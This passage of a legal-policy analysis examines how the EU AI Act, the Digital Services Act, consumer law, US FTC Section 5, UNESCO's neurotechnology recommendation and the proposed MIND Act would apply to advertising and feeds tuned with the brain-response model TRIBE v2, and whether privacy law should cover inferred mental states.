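Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to prohibiting the manipulation that critics of TRIBE v2 fear. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers both supplying and using an AI system. A breach must involve a forbidden technique, a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

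The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. If viewers can see and hear everything in an advertisement edited with TRIBE v2, it is not subliminal merely because they don't know how the editor made it. A flash too brief to notice would be subliminal. An advertisement tuned to make people anxious is better described as "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, give background sounds or images that alter people's mood as an example of manipulative techniques.

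It is also unclear what it means for an AI system to "deploy" a technique. If an agency scores fifty drafts of a video on its own computer and publishes the winner, viewers see an ordinary video. The agency could argue that its staff used the technique and the software only ranked the drafts. That defence would be weaker for a feed that selected clips by predicted brain response while people scrolled.

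Under the Act, a technique distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, so it is no defence that a company only wanted higher engagement. Proof would still be difficult. In the earlier example of an election advertisement, using a weak predictor to choose the best of 100 variants changed 5,000 votes among ten million viewers, or one in 2,000, and nobody could identify those viewers. But the Act refers to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator may be able to rely on statistical evidence from an experiment.

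The harm must be significant, and must either occur or be reasonably likely. The Act's introductory recitals mention serious effects on physical health, mental health and financial interests. Losing the price of a cinema ticket would not qualify, but a teenager's lost sleep might if the feed kept her up night after night and her health suffered. A changed vote is harder to count as significant harm because the voter loses neither money nor health, though the effect on an election could be serious.

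Article 5(1)(b) may be easier to apply in the teenager's case. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique.

The recitals also state that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. Most uses of the tools marketers have built on TRIBE v2 would therefore be legal under the Act, especially while there is no evidence that the tools' scores influence viewers. The Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover these tools either. Those rules apply to systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, whereas TRIBE v2 needs only the clip.

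### EU rules on platforms and advertising

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, contains a broader ban that does not require significant harm. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It covers interfaces rather than the content of videos, so a video that someone edited with a brain model and uploaded would probably fall outside it. Regulators have applied it to interface design. In October 2025, for example, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had made it needlessly confusing to report illegal content.

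Article 26 bans advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or political opinions. Under this rule, a platform could not use an inference that Ana was depressed to target advertisements at her. The rule would not affect an advertisement chosen for its average predicted response and shown to everyone, because that involves no profiling.

The DSA's rules on systemic risk look more promising. The largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, children and users' mental wellbeing, and test how their recommendation systems contribute to those risks. If Meta ranked videos by predicted brain response, it would have to consider the effects even if it used no personal data. Unlike outsiders, the Commission can demand information about how the ranking works. It relied partly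 on these rules in February 2026, when it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law.

Older consumer law may be enough for ordinary selling. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading advertising that is likely to change what the average consumer buys. A studio that advertised a family drama as a thriller could break this rule even without using AI, and regulators would not have to prove significant harm. The directive does not cover votes, but a separate EU regulation has required labels on political advertisements since October 2025, along with information about who paid for them and how the sponsor targeted them. It does not require campaigns to disclose that they used a brain model to choose wording or music. Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect, so the concern on its platforms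 there is now mainly unpaid posts.

### Consumer protection in the United States

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use Section 5 against misuse of neural data, though Section 5 offers narrower protection than state privacy laws.

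A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Using TRIBE v2 to choose a truthful advertisement would not meet this test. Not disclosing this probably wouldn't either, since companies do not have to disclose their focus groups.

Unfairness fits manipulation more closely. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the agency's policy, a small injury to a large number of people can be substantial. The FTC would have most trouble showing that viewers could not reasonably avoid the injury, because they can close the app. It could answer that a company exploited an obstacle to free choice, such as a child's fatigue, but it would need evidence of that.

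Section 5 largely does not cover political advertisements, because it concerns commerce and the US constitution strongly protects political speech. State privacy laws also offer little protection against manipulation. Vermont's act defines "dark patterns" as interfaces that undermine people's autonomy or choices, but the definition serves mainly to establish that agreement obtained through one does not count as consent.

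The FTC might find it easiest to bring a Section 5 case against companies that sell brain scores. Companies need evidence for factual claims about their products, including claims they make to business customers. In 2016 the makers of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that they had advertised mental benefits without adequate evidence. The FTC could similarly examine the evidence behind a company's claim that its tool predicts whether viewers will stop scrolling.

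### UNESCO's recommendation and the MIND Act

The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. According to a brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers neural data and other data that could be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements, variations in heart rate and skin conductance. The brochure explains that these other data are included because they raise similar ethical and human rights issues.

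According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, UNESCO's recommendation also asks governments to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommendation systems, restrict its use for nudging people, and make specific rules for neuromarketing. These proposals could affect TRIBE v2 if governments decided that using a model trained on brain recordings counts as using neural data. If they counted only the viewer's own data, a feed that ranked videos by a group prediction would not be covered. The recommendation is not legally binding, so either reading would have force only after a country put it into law.

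The proposed US MIND Act would begin with a study. Senators Maria Cantwell, Chuck Schumer and Ed Markey introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*, lists it as still with the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The proposed MIND Act defines neural data much as the states do, as information from measuring a nervous system with neurotechnology. But the FTC study it would require would also cover related data that can reveal people's cognitive, emotional or psychological states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). The FTC would have a year to report on risks and gaps in the law. Vermont has already ordered a smaller study under a separate act, H.814.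 Legislators removed that bill's enforceable rules before passing it, and the state's AI advisory council must recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

### Whether the law should cover inferred mental states

The case for covering inferences is that people object to others knowing their state of mind, whatever the method. Victory describes a company that infers someone's emotions from their heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech. These inferences could reveal more than a brain recording, but California and Montana exclude such information from their definitions. A law that protects only measurements also gives companies a reason to infer what they would need consent to measure.

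Some legislators accept this argument. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that several recent state proposals expressly include information derived from behaviour, while others exclude it.

Opponents argue that such a rule has no obvious limit. When California was considering its bill, the trade association TechNet complained that covering the peripheral nervous system could make mouse movements count as sensitive data and discourage carmakers from monitoring drivers' eyes for fatigue. The exclusion of inferred data addresses part of that complaint. Delaware's decision to include inferences has drawn similar objections. *Delaware HB 380*, a blog post by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance, reports that industry groups fear it could subject routine analytics and online shopping data to strict consent rules.

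Delaware's approach is more limited than these objections suggest, because it covers only inferences that reveal something on a list of sensitive subjects. A shop could still infer that a customer likes hiking boots. The list seems a better way to protect Ana than deciding whether a prediction is neural, because it would treat a conclusion that she is depressed the same whether it came from a headset, her viewing history or TRIBE v2.

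Group predictions are different because they are not inferences about any particular person. A privacy law broad enough to cover them would have to regulate forecasts of how people in general will react to something. Film studios make such forecasts when they hold test screenings, newspapers when they compare headlines, and health agencies when they test warnings on a focus group. It is unclear whose consent they would need, since the eventual audience is unknown when the test takes place and the forecast reveals nothing about its members.

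A narrower law could cover only forecasts made with brain models. This would leave test screenings alone, but companies could easily avoid it. In several of the tests by Rodrigues and by Sahu and Pandey, TRIBE v2's video features worked at least as well without the brain-prediction step. A company could drop that step, keep tuning its videos the same way and fall outside the law. The company would still be subject to rules on what the tuning does to viewers, such as the EU's ban on harmful manipulation and its duties on systemic risk.
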